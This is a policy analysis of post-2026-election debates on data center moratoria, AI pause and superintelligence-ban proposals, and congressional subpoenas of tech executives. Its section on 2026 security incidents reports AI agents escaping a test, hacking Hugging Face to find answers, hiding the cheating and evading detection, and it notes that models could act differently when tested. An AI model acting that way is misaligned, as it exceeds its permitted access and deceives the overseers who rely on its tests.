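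Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said developers needed to keep building trust with communities. He expected the winners to try to enact the moratoria they had pledged and warned of "real world consequences", including lost tax revenue for the places that would have hosted data centers.

Analysts quickly listed the companies that could lose business. Morgan Stanley named MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital among the developers most exposed to Texas, and said power companies such as Vistra and NRG could be vulnerable too. Baird thought a moratorium could hurt the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave. But a halt to new building might help some owners of finished data centers by making their space scarcer.

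TD Cowen analysts thought Abbott's "lame-duck-permitting push" would make Democrats press Hinojosa harder and reduce the chance of an early deal between her and developers. If so, the permits may help the companies that got them but hurt those still waiting.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell on November 5 to 11% below its earlier high. The vote probably explains only part of that decline, because the wider market had risen the day after the election and Hansen reported that investors were also anxious about how much debt was funding the data center boom.

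### The case for building

Kemp has defended data centers more strongly than almost any other governor. *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he said poor parts of Georgia were begging for the jobs. The state's auditors found that a large project employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction. A region that keeps attracting projects can offer electricians and pipefitters steady work for years.

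There are far fewer permanent jobs. The auditors found that a data center typically has fewer than 50, and that all of Georgia's data centers had just under 1,900 in 2025. The $2.5 billion in forgone taxes works out to about $1.3 million per permanent job for one year. This is somewhat unfair to the industry, because it leaves out construction workers and because much of the untaxed equipment is for sites that haven't hired their staff yet. But even if the true figure is a fifth of that, Georgia could create jobs more cheaply in other ways.

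The argument about tax revenue is stronger for counties than for states. Because its equipment is expensive, a data center can bring a small county a lot of property tax while adding few children to its schools. Critics reply that many local governments also waive part of that tax to attract the project. Where a county hasn't done so, a moratorium means losing substantial revenue, and the people affected may live far from the voters who wanted the pause.

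Supporters also argue that the US needs data centers to stay ahead of China in AI. This is a good argument against a long national moratorium, but it is weaker against a pause in one state, since a developer turned away from Georgia can usually build elsewhere in the US. The argument gets stronger as more states adopt limits, and 12 winning governors already support a ban or moratorium. Making data centers pay their full costs would slow construction much less, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI compared with the chips.

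## Abdul El-Sayed's call to pause frontier AI and ban superintelligence

A moratorium on data centers limits where companies can put their computers, but Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's next senator, also wants to stop companies from using those computers to train more powerful AI. He is a doctor and progressive Democrat who used to run the health department of Wayne County, which includes Detroit. He beat the Republican Mike Rogers by about 7 points for an open seat and will be the first Muslim senator, according to Mesa (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects*.

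### From public ownership to a pause

In June 2026 El-Sayed was mainly concerned with who owns AI. His platform, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies and every American a yearly dividend. The public would also choose a majority of the board at each company developing frontier AI. The 50% stake was the idea of Bernie Sanders, who wanted a one-time tax that the companies would pay in stock. Bridge Michigan reported that El-Sayed was the only candidate in the race to call for public ownership.

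El-Sayed wanted a treaty with the authority to pause dangerous AI development, though he did not yet ask for an immediate halt. He also wanted a safety review for any AI that helps build other AI. On data centers, he told Bridge Michigan that the federal government should set minimum rules to protect every town, but he had not called for a national moratorium.

El-Sayed called for a pause in AI development on September 9, after several Anthropic researchers warned that AI could go rogue and wipe out humanity, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*. Six days earlier, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at most intellectual tasks.

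*AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), published on the campaign's website on October 13, sets out El-Sayed's full plan. The plan is stricter than the June platform because it would ban AI that takes over AI research instead of subjecting it to review, and would make new AI data centers wait until the pause ends.

El-Sayed doesn't seem to have changed the plan since he won. Mesa reports remarks from his victory party about Rogers and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, but none about AI.

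### The security incidents of 2026

The plan cites three incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). More than 1,000 agents took part, and OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some reports mention only two models, which is consistent with this count because a company can run hundreds of agents on copies of the same model.

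In another incident, OpenAI agents interfered with the websites of the Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the third, agents hacked Australia's public health system.

Sanders's office quoted some of the messages that the agents in the July incident sent one another, including "We should obey collective." These messages are weak evidence of what the agents were trying to do, since models learn to write from human text, including science fiction. The break-in is much better evidence of danger, because the agents did something their developers had forbidden and nobody noticed for days.

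The July incident also happened inside a company during testing, so a law that applied only when a model goes on sale would not have covered it. But none of the systems involved was superintelligent, so the incidents support rules on containment and monitoring more strongly than they support a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can reply that companies unable to contain today's agents are unlikely to contain more capable ones.

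### The plan and the Sanders–Casar bill

El-Sayed's plan builds on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders presented on September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The right-hand column of the table follows the summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

| Subject | El-Sayed's plan | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
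|---|---|---|
| What stops at once | Training and release of the most powerful systems, and new AI data centers | Advanced AI development |
| When the pause ends | When safety rules and enforcement exist and independent scientists certify safety | When a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a review process |
| Permanent ban | Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence, including AI able to disempower humanity |
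| Shutdown | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and must hold drills | The agency supervises the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown |
| Regulator | Cabinet-level agency that can inspect labs, block releases and order shutdowns | Cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers |
| Breach reports | Within 24 hours | Not in the summary |

In recursive self-improvement, AI takes over the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does the research faster. El-Sayed wants to ban it because it could lead to superintelligence without the public knowing.

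Under the bill, people who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

The shutdown requirement has the broadest support. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

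El-Sayed's 24-hour deadline is much stricter, but it would not have helped much in July if it starts when a company discovers the breach, because OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A short deadline is useful only if the law also requires monitoring good enough to detect an escape.

The plan would require a report every time a system breaks out of a test, accesses something without permission, or misleads its testers. Companies deliberately test for deception, so a busy laboratory could have to file reports every day, and regulators could miss the important ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to a similar problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

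### Which systems count as the most powerful

A freeze on "the most powerful AI systems" needs a test that a company can apply before it starts training, and the usual test is how much computing power the training will take. A 2025 Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, covers any system whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill-summary site CongressDocket.

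Such a limit is fairly easy to check, because training at that scale is hard to hide. A top chip of 2023 can perform roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a company would have to run about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could look for sites that large by tracking chip sales and electricity use.

Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability, a company can build an equally capable model and stay under the limit. Hawley's bill allows the energy secretary to propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it, which could take longer than developing the next model. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous systems, but also many harmless ones.

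Superintelligence is harder to define. The Sanders–Casar summary defines it as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of late 2026 already match most people in mathematics, programming and many kinds of writing. Read literally, the definition could cover products that millions of people use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. El-Sayed's wording, AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks", sets a higher threshold but leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field.

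The ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar gap. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. It isn't clear how much of this work a model could do before it had, in the plan's words, taken "control of AI frontier research."

### Can anyone certify that AI is safe?

The plan has two different standards for ending the pause. In one passage, independent scientists must certify safety, while in another the pause lasts until guardrails "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated."

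If the second standard really means zero risk, nobody could meet it and the pause would be permanent. Regulators don't require zero risk from nuclear power or from new drugs, which El-Sayed holds up as a model. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects if the benefits are greater. The US nuclear regulator's goal is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death.

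The first standard could work if the law set an acceptable level of risk. The plan cites estimates that AI has up to a 10% chance of ending humanity within a decade, or about 1% a year. A limit of one in a million a year would be 10,000 times lower without requiring zero risk. But 10% is the high end of a set of guesses, and scientists would have trouble showing that a system met any such limit. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from past failures, but scientists have no such record for AI ending humanity.

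The scientists would have to rely mostly on tests of what a model can and will do. Even PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, warns against relying fully on such tests. A model could pass because the testers missed an ability, or because it behaved differently during the test.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have supported a looser condition. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), they want to ban superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Consensus is vague too, but people could at least recognize it. Their ban could end, whereas El-Sayed's is permanent.

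The Sanders–Casar pause would be the easiest to end, because ending it depends only on setting up an agency with rules and a review process. That is also its weakness, since an agency can publish rules before anyone knows whether they work. The agency would also need experts who understand frontier models, most of whom work for AI companies. El-Sayed wants to bar its officials from ever profiting from the companies they regulate, which would protect the agency's independence but make hiring harder.

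### China

The most serious objection is that China might continue while the US stops. If Chinese companies are a year behind and keep their pace, an 18-month American pause would leave them six months ahead, and the same dangerous technology would be developed under a different government.

El-Sayed's argument for government action strengthens this objection. His plan rests partly on the idea that no AI company can stop the race alone. No country can either, so a national pause works in the long run only as a step toward an international one.

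Both plans address this. El-Sayed's June platform included tracking advanced chips and negotiating a treaty to limit computing power. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. The features that would let inspectors find large training runs in the US would also help them verify a treaty, but China would have to let them in. China might agree if its leaders also feared losing control of AI, or it might sign and use the time to catch up.

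Export controls could slow Chinese companies during the negotiations, but not indefinitely, so a pause of a few months would risk much less than an open-ended one. The demand to eliminate all risk makes El-Sayed's pause look open-ended.

Supporters also reply that being first is worth little if nobody can control the resulting AI. That is a good argument if the danger is as high as they think, but someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 could reasonably worry more about China.

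### Dismissals and other objections

Rogers called concerns about AI "fearmongering", according to Avachat. He had endorsed Trump's AI policy framework, and in March he told voters that the US could "lead the charge or fall behind." He pointed to progress in medicine, manufacturing and farming.

A pause would delay some of those benefits, but people would keep the ones they already have, because El-Sayed's freeze covers the training and release of new systems. The harm from the delay would depend on how long the pause lasted. Two years without better AI could matter a lot to someone with a disease that it might help cure.

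El-Sayed's campaign responded to Rogers partly by attacking his finances, citing a report that he had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that could profit from AI and data centers. Candidates disclose their investments in broad ranges, so the actual amount may be much smaller. The investments give voters a reason to question Rogers's motives, but they don't affect whether he is right about the risk.

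Trump dismissed the existential dangers as a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy." Calling them a hoax doesn't refute the evidence from July, since OpenAI itself reported the incident. His administration also took the subject more seriously than his words suggest, as he ordered federal agencies in June to work on the security of frontier models.

Some Democrats also objected to El-Sayed's approach. In June a spokesperson for Mallory McMorrow, one of his primary opponents, said that regulating AI like a utility would be slow and expensive, and warned against "slogans or purity tests." McMorrow wanted independent safety reviews without public ownership.

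A pause could also make AI more dangerous later. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, the first model they train afterward could be a much bigger jump than any before it. PauseAI acknowledges that a pause can backfire if governments do it badly. El-Sayed's halt to new data centers would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't stop companies from improving their methods.

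### Did the issue affect the Michigan result?

AI probably didn't decide the general election. El-Sayed won by about 7 points, and more than 4.8 million people voted, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026). About 170,000 El-Sayed voters would have had to switch to Rogers to change the outcome. El-Sayed's full plan came out only three weeks before election day, when people were already returning absentee ballots.

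The campaign was mostly about issues other than AI. Mesa describes Israel as the center of the race and doesn't mention AI. In the last week, Haley Stevens, the Democratic congresswoman whom El-Sayed had narrowly beaten in the primary, endorsed Rogers. By mid-October outside groups had spent nearly $95 million helping Rogers in the general election and $42 million helping El-Sayed.

In 2024, Rogers lost the race for Michigan's other Senate seat to the Democrat Elissa Slotkin by about a third of a point. His margin worsened by less than 7 points over the next two years, while the national House vote moved nearly 17 points toward the Democrats. This doesn't suggest that El-Sayed's position won him many extra votes, though it could have made up for some he lost over Israel or his support for Medicare for All, a government health plan for everyone.

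It is more plausible that AI mattered in the primary, because El-Sayed won it by only about 1 point. But he hadn't yet called for a pause, and nothing shows how many Democrats voted for him because of his views on public ownership.

His victory shows that a candidate can propose something this drastic and still win a competitive state, at least in a very good year for Democrats.

### Slotkin and other supporters

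From January, both of Michigan's senators will support a pause. On December 6, Slotkin called for an immediate halt to developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, presents AI as a matter of national security. Her support matters because the idea had mostly come from the party's left.

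Slotkin mainly wants a pause, while El-Sayed and Sanders also want a permanent ban on superintelligence. She answers the objection about China by proposing to stop chip sales. She also wants a regulatory agency and an "AI Bill of Rights", according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026).

El-Sayed's most unusual proposal is a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, which oversaw military and civilian nuclear technology. A single committee could develop more expertise than the many that now share the subject. It could also grow too close to the AI industry, as critics came to believe the atomic committee had with the nuclear industry. Congress abolished that committee in 1977.

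Sanders was already pressing for a pause in August, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). His office later pointed out that all three companies had once promised to stop or delay development if the technology got ahead of their safeguards. Some of the policies go back at least to March 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed a mandatory off-switch and a moratorium on AI that could escape human control.

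More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July asking the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to an article on the website of Ted Lieu's office. The statement suggests that many people in the industry want the option to slow down, though it is weaker than a call to stop now.

The Democrats most likely to run for president in 2028 mostly avoided the question, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called this "a big strategic error."

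### The votes a pause would need

Bills normally go first to a committee, where most die. Sanders's data center moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it in March (U.S. Senate, 2026). Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in January. Democratic committee chairs could then give it a hearing, and both chambers would have to pass the same text. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

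| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could gain up to two more House seats in Louisiana's runoffs, which would reduce the 30 to 28.

The assumption that every Democrat votes yes is very optimistic. Tim Kaine and John Fetterman oppose even a national halt to data centers, and supporters need another Republican for each Democrat who votes no. Hawley may not join them, because his bill would require the government to test advanced AI, not stop companies from building it.

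Changing the Senate's 60-vote rule wouldn't help, because Trump could still veto the bill. He will be president until January 2029, shortly after the new Congress ends. A pause or a ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely to become law before then, unless Trump changes his mind or an incident far worse than July's changes many Republicans' minds.

Narrower rules have a better chance of passing. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune in September. People familiar with the talks considered it the only realistic option before the midterms, IAPP reported. OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. A shutdown requirement or a deadline for reporting breaches could fit into such a bill, or into a defense bill that Trump would be reluctant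 to veto.

Slotkin's joint committee doesn't need Trump's approval, because Congress can create one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Supporters might still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on the resolution.

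## Whether the new Congress can subpoena technology executives

A subpoena doesn't need Trump's approval, as Rogelberg noted. From January, Democratic committee chairs can order Elon Musk or any other technology executive to testify and hand over documents. Forcing an executive who refuses to comply is much harder, because the usual punishment depends on Trump's Justice Department.

Few executives go that far, but Congress may not learn much from those who testify. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, answered questions on December 1 for House committees that Republicans still run. He was under oath, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The session lasted nearly 12 hours, and NPR based *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) on the transcript. The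 House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists what he couldn't remember after 27 days to prepare, including how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to a customer called Megaspeed and why it had stopped. The head of a company that size may honestly not know one customer's orders, but Huang could have looked them up.

### Letters about keeping records

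Until January, Democrats can only ask. Several have sent preservation letters, which tell people to keep records that a later investigation may need.

| Date in 2026 | Sender | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30 | House Democrats | Donald Trump | His chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot |
| November 12 | Zoe Lofgren, top Democrat on the House Science Committee | Over 30 companies, people and agencies | Matters the committee oversees |
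| November 13 | Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Elon Musk and SpaceX | Limits on Starlink in Ukraine |
| November 18 | Robert Garcia, top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee | 12 people around Trump | Trump family business, corporate corruption, immigration enforcement, the Jeffrey Epstein files |

*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) described the October demand as a preview of what Trump would face if Democrats won the House.

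The letter to Musk is the most specific. From October 13 to 24, restrictions on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, and its military version, Starshield, disrupted the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. Musk said the US military, and ultimately Trump, had made the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits on its own, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision rested with the company. The letter, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), asks SpaceX to keep its contracts, network logs and communications with Trump and the Pentagon, and to confirm this in writing by November 30. Political Wire's *Democrats Ask Musk to Preserve Documents On Starlink* (2026) identifies the senders as the committee's Democrats. Their leader, Jeanne Shaheen, is retiring, so someone else will have to decide whether to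 issue a subpoena.

Garcia's letters deal with technology companies less directly. One went to the head of the Trust for the National Mall, which collects donations for Trump's White House ballroom. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) names Nvidia as a top donor that allegedly received favorable regulatory treatment. A favorable decision after a donation is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the donation led to the decision.

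Gooding's *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats' Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* reports that White House Counsel Will Scharf replied that officials could ignore the letters because Democrats would not hold power until January. Scharf is right that a minority member's letter is not an order, but federal law makes it a crime to corruptly destroy documents to keep them from a congressional proceeding, even one that hasn't begun. Someone who deletes files after receiving a letter will have difficulty claiming ignorance. Lofgren warns in her letters that ignoring them may count as deliberate obstruction, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026).

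### What Democrats have said they will investigate

Democrats have promised far more than they have put in letters. In a Politico story of October 20, two likely chairs discussed Musk. Lofgren called the number of his conflicts of interest "astounding", and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted a full accounting of the damage done by Musk and DOGE, the cost-cutting office he led. Raw Story's *Trump's 'original sin' in crosshairs of looming Congressional investigation list* (2026) names other possible subjects of investigation, including SpaceX's NASA contracts and Tesla's clean-energy subsidies.

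On election night Garcia told the administration to "LAWYER UP." After Musk said he was "not MAGA", Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona answered, "You are still getting a subpoena" (Spencer, *Elon Musk 'Still Getting a Subpoena,' Top Dems Warn*, November 19, 2026). Gallego can't issue a subpoena alone, so he was predicting what a committee would do.

Nvidia became a higher priority for congressional investigation on November 23, when its board reinstated Huang as chief executive after pressure from Trump. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected the reactions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Huang and Nvidia's board still owed Congress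 answers about export controls. Several Republicans were also angry, including Senator John Curtis of Utah, who wanted to know who in the government had advised the board.

Plans to investigate AI policy are vaguer. In *Corporate America's Trump trap*, Basu (2026) wrote on October 30 that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was among the AI leaders likely to face questions about pressing Trump to back off safety regulation. Basu named no committee leader who had promised to question them, so this is closer to a forecast than a plan. An investigation of data centers is more likely. *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says that key Democrats in both chambers are already examining whether data centers shift their costs onto other customers.

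Democrats also have a tactical reason to start with companies. They expect the administration to resist subpoenas, so they plan to target the private firms and individuals who made deals with it, according to an MS NOW report cited in Raw Story's *Clever end-run around Trump’s looming subpoena defiance outlined by Dems* (2026). Companies usually have their own copies of contracts and emails, and they have fewer legal grounds than the White House for withholding them.

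### From the first day to a subpoena

1. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. The House adopts its rules, and both chambers appoint committee members.
2. Each committee adopts its own rules, which say who may issue a subpoena. Most House committees let the chair do it alone. Many Senate committees require either the senior Republican's consent or a committee vote, which Democrats can win.
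3. The chair normally asks for documents or testimony first, and issues a subpoena if the answer is unsatisfactory.
4. The witness complies, negotiates or refuses.

Garcia could probably issue his first subpoenas within weeks, and PBS News' *Rep. Garcia says voters gave Democrats a mandate to pursue accountability* (2026) reports that he plans to move quickly. House subpoenas expire when the Congress that issued them ends, so a witness who stalls until January 2029 might never have to comply.

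Most disputes over subpoenas end in negotiation between lawyers over dates, which documents matter and whether the executive will speak in public. In November 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of X, Snap and Discord to discuss child safety. X, which Musk already owned, and Discord refused to accept delivery, so the committee had the US Marshals deliver the subpoenas. All three executives testified about ten weeks later.

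### What a committee may ask

Congress can investigate only to help it do its own work, which is mainly writing laws. The Supreme Court interpreted this rule generously in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption, and it subpoenaed his brother, who ran a bank in Ohio. When the brother did not appear, the Senate had him arrested. The Court sided with the Senate, although the brother was a private citizen and the Senate had not announced a bill. The Court found it sufficient that Congress could legislate about the Justice Department and that the information might help.

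*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits Congress's power to investigate. John Watkins, a union organizer, told a House committee about his own past but refused to name people who he believed had left the Communist movement. The Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court also said that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure" and may not investigate solely to punish someone. Scharf quoted the case in a letter to Garcia.

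*Watkins* is less of a threat to the Democrats' plans than Scharf implied. Two years after that decision, the Court said in *Barenblatt v. United States* that judges should not examine lawmakers' motives if an inquiry has a valid purpose. The senators who wrote to Musk twice mentioned possible legislation, and Congress can plainly legislate on satellite contracts and export controls. A committee would have a much weaker legal case for asking Musk why he supported Ken Paxton.

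A stricter test protects a president's own papers. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees wanted Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told judges to consider four things:

- whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena is broader than it needs to be
- how well Congress has shown what legislation it has in mind
- how much of a burden the subpoena places on the president

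The test applied even though private firms held the records, so a subpoena to xAI for Trump's Grok chats would probably have to pass it, while one to SpaceX for its contracts would not. Trump's messages to Musk fall in between because they are also Musk's. The dispute over the accountants' records took more than three years to settle, and by then Trump had left office.

### Executive privilege and private companies

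Executive privilege lets a president keep certain advice and internal discussions secret. It belongs to the government, so neither Zuckerberg nor Huang could claim it himself, and it would rarely cover what a company says on its own behalf. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users*, a 2001 case about public records, the Supreme Court ruled that letters from Native American tribes seeking water for themselves were not internal government deliberations. By the same reasoning, a technology company that urges Trump to loosen AI rules is lobbying him rather than giving him confidential advice.

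Musk is a harder case because he worked for the government from January to May 2025, and the White House told a court that he was a senior adviser to the president. Trump could reasonably claim executive privilege over advice Musk gave in that job. The claim would not cover SpaceX's internal emails. It would be weak for records about the Starlink restrictions, which came more than a year after he left, though parts of those records may be classified.

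If Trump used the Grok chats to think through official decisions, his lawyers could claim that they are privileged. A committee could reply that he had shared them with a private company. No court seems to have decided whether sharing them in this way ends the privilege.

### When an executive refuses

If a witness refuses a subpoena, the committee usually votes on holding the witness in contempt, and then the full chamber does. Democrats have more than enough votes in the House. The case then goes to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, because refusing a valid subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. The law describes taking such a case to a grand jury as the prosecutor's duty, but the Justice Department has long maintained that it may decline. Joe Biden's Justice Department prosecuted only two of the four Trump associates whom the House held in contempt over the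 January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute Musk.

A refusal would still carry some risk. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who defies a subpoena in 2027 could be charged under the president who takes office in 2029. A pardon could remove that risk. Trump has promised Musk a preemptive pardon, according to *Subpoena Elon Musk and hold him accountable for DOGE!*, a petition from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. But a pardon covers only past conduct, so Trump would have to issue one after Musk refused, even if he had already pardoned him.

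An early pardon could make it harder for Musk to stay silent. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to answer if their answers could help convict them, and a pardon removes that danger for the federal crimes it covers, but not for state crimes. Companies have no such right, so SpaceX would have to produce its records even if Musk refused to answer questions.

Congress can also go to court without the Justice Department. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal judge to order a witness to comply, and a witness who disobeys the judge can face daily fines or jail. The full Senate must first vote to sue, and opponents can probably force a 60-vote threshold, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They might get those votes to enforce a subpoena against Nvidia. Getting them for Musk would be harder, both because he paid for so many Republican campaigns and because the law exempts officials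 who refuse by claiming a government privilege, which he might do for his work at DOGE. The House has no equivalent law. It has sued anyway, but the courts have never settled whether it may.

The best precedent is the case of Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified-ads site Backpage. A Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed him in October 2015, and he failed to appear in November. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue him. In August a judge ordered him to hand over documents, and in September the Supreme Court refused to delay the order. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena. Ferrer came to the hearing that month and invoked the Fifth Amendment.

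On the schedule of the Backpage case, a subpoena issued in March 2027 would lead to a report in June 2028, during the presidential campaign. But no senator was defending Backpage, and a lawsuit against Musk would probably take longer.

Each chamber could also arrest a witness itself, as the Senate did with Daugherty's brother. Neither has done so since the 1930s, and the House seems very unlikely to detain the world's richest man at the Capitol.

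### Accountability or revenge

The case for investigating Musk rests on the power he held. Moynihan (2026) argues in *Investigating Elon* that anyone who uses public power and resources must answer for how they used them. Musk's companies had federal contracts while he was helping to shrink the agencies that award and police such contracts, and voters had no chance to remove him. The Starlink dispute is also a good reason for a subpoena. Musk and two cabinet secretaries have given conflicting accounts of who can limit a network that soldiers depend on, and Congress can't write a sensible law about such limits without knowing who imposed them.

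Critics reply that Democrats want to punish Musk for helping Republicans, an accusation Charles (2026) makes in the title of *Inside the Secret Dem Plot to Weaponize Congress Against Elon Musk*. Some Democrats have made the accusation easier to believe. Representative Greg Casar gave Musk's political spending as a reason to investigate him. Representative Analilia Mejia said Democrats would "toss out subpoenas like Mardi Gras beads" (Gooding, 2026, *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin*).

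In a letter to Garcia dated November 9, Scharf warned that such threats "may cross the line into blatant criminality". CBS News' *Top White House lawyer warns of "blatant criminality" in Democrats' investigations push* describes this as a warning that subpoenas could lead to investigations by the executive branch. Legal experts broadly disagreed, according to NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026), and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for legislative acts, which include issuing subpoenas. Garcia answered that Congress's authority comes from the Constitution, "not from the permission of the White House" (Skinner, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*, 2026).

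The objection is a weak legal defense but a reasonable political warning. Executives who expect a subpoena whenever the other party wins may stop giving openly and donate through groups that hide their donors. But if political donations made a contractor immune from questions, every contractor would have a reason to donate. A fair committee would treat a Democratic donor with the same contracts and access the same way, but nobody can test that while Trump awards the contracts.

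Support from both parties would make the inquiries harder to dismiss as revenge. The Nvidia investigation has that support, since Republican chairs questioned Huang even after Trump had helped him get his job back. The Starlink inquiry had some as well when the Republican senator Thom Tillis joined Shaheen in October in asking the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but both senators leave office in January.
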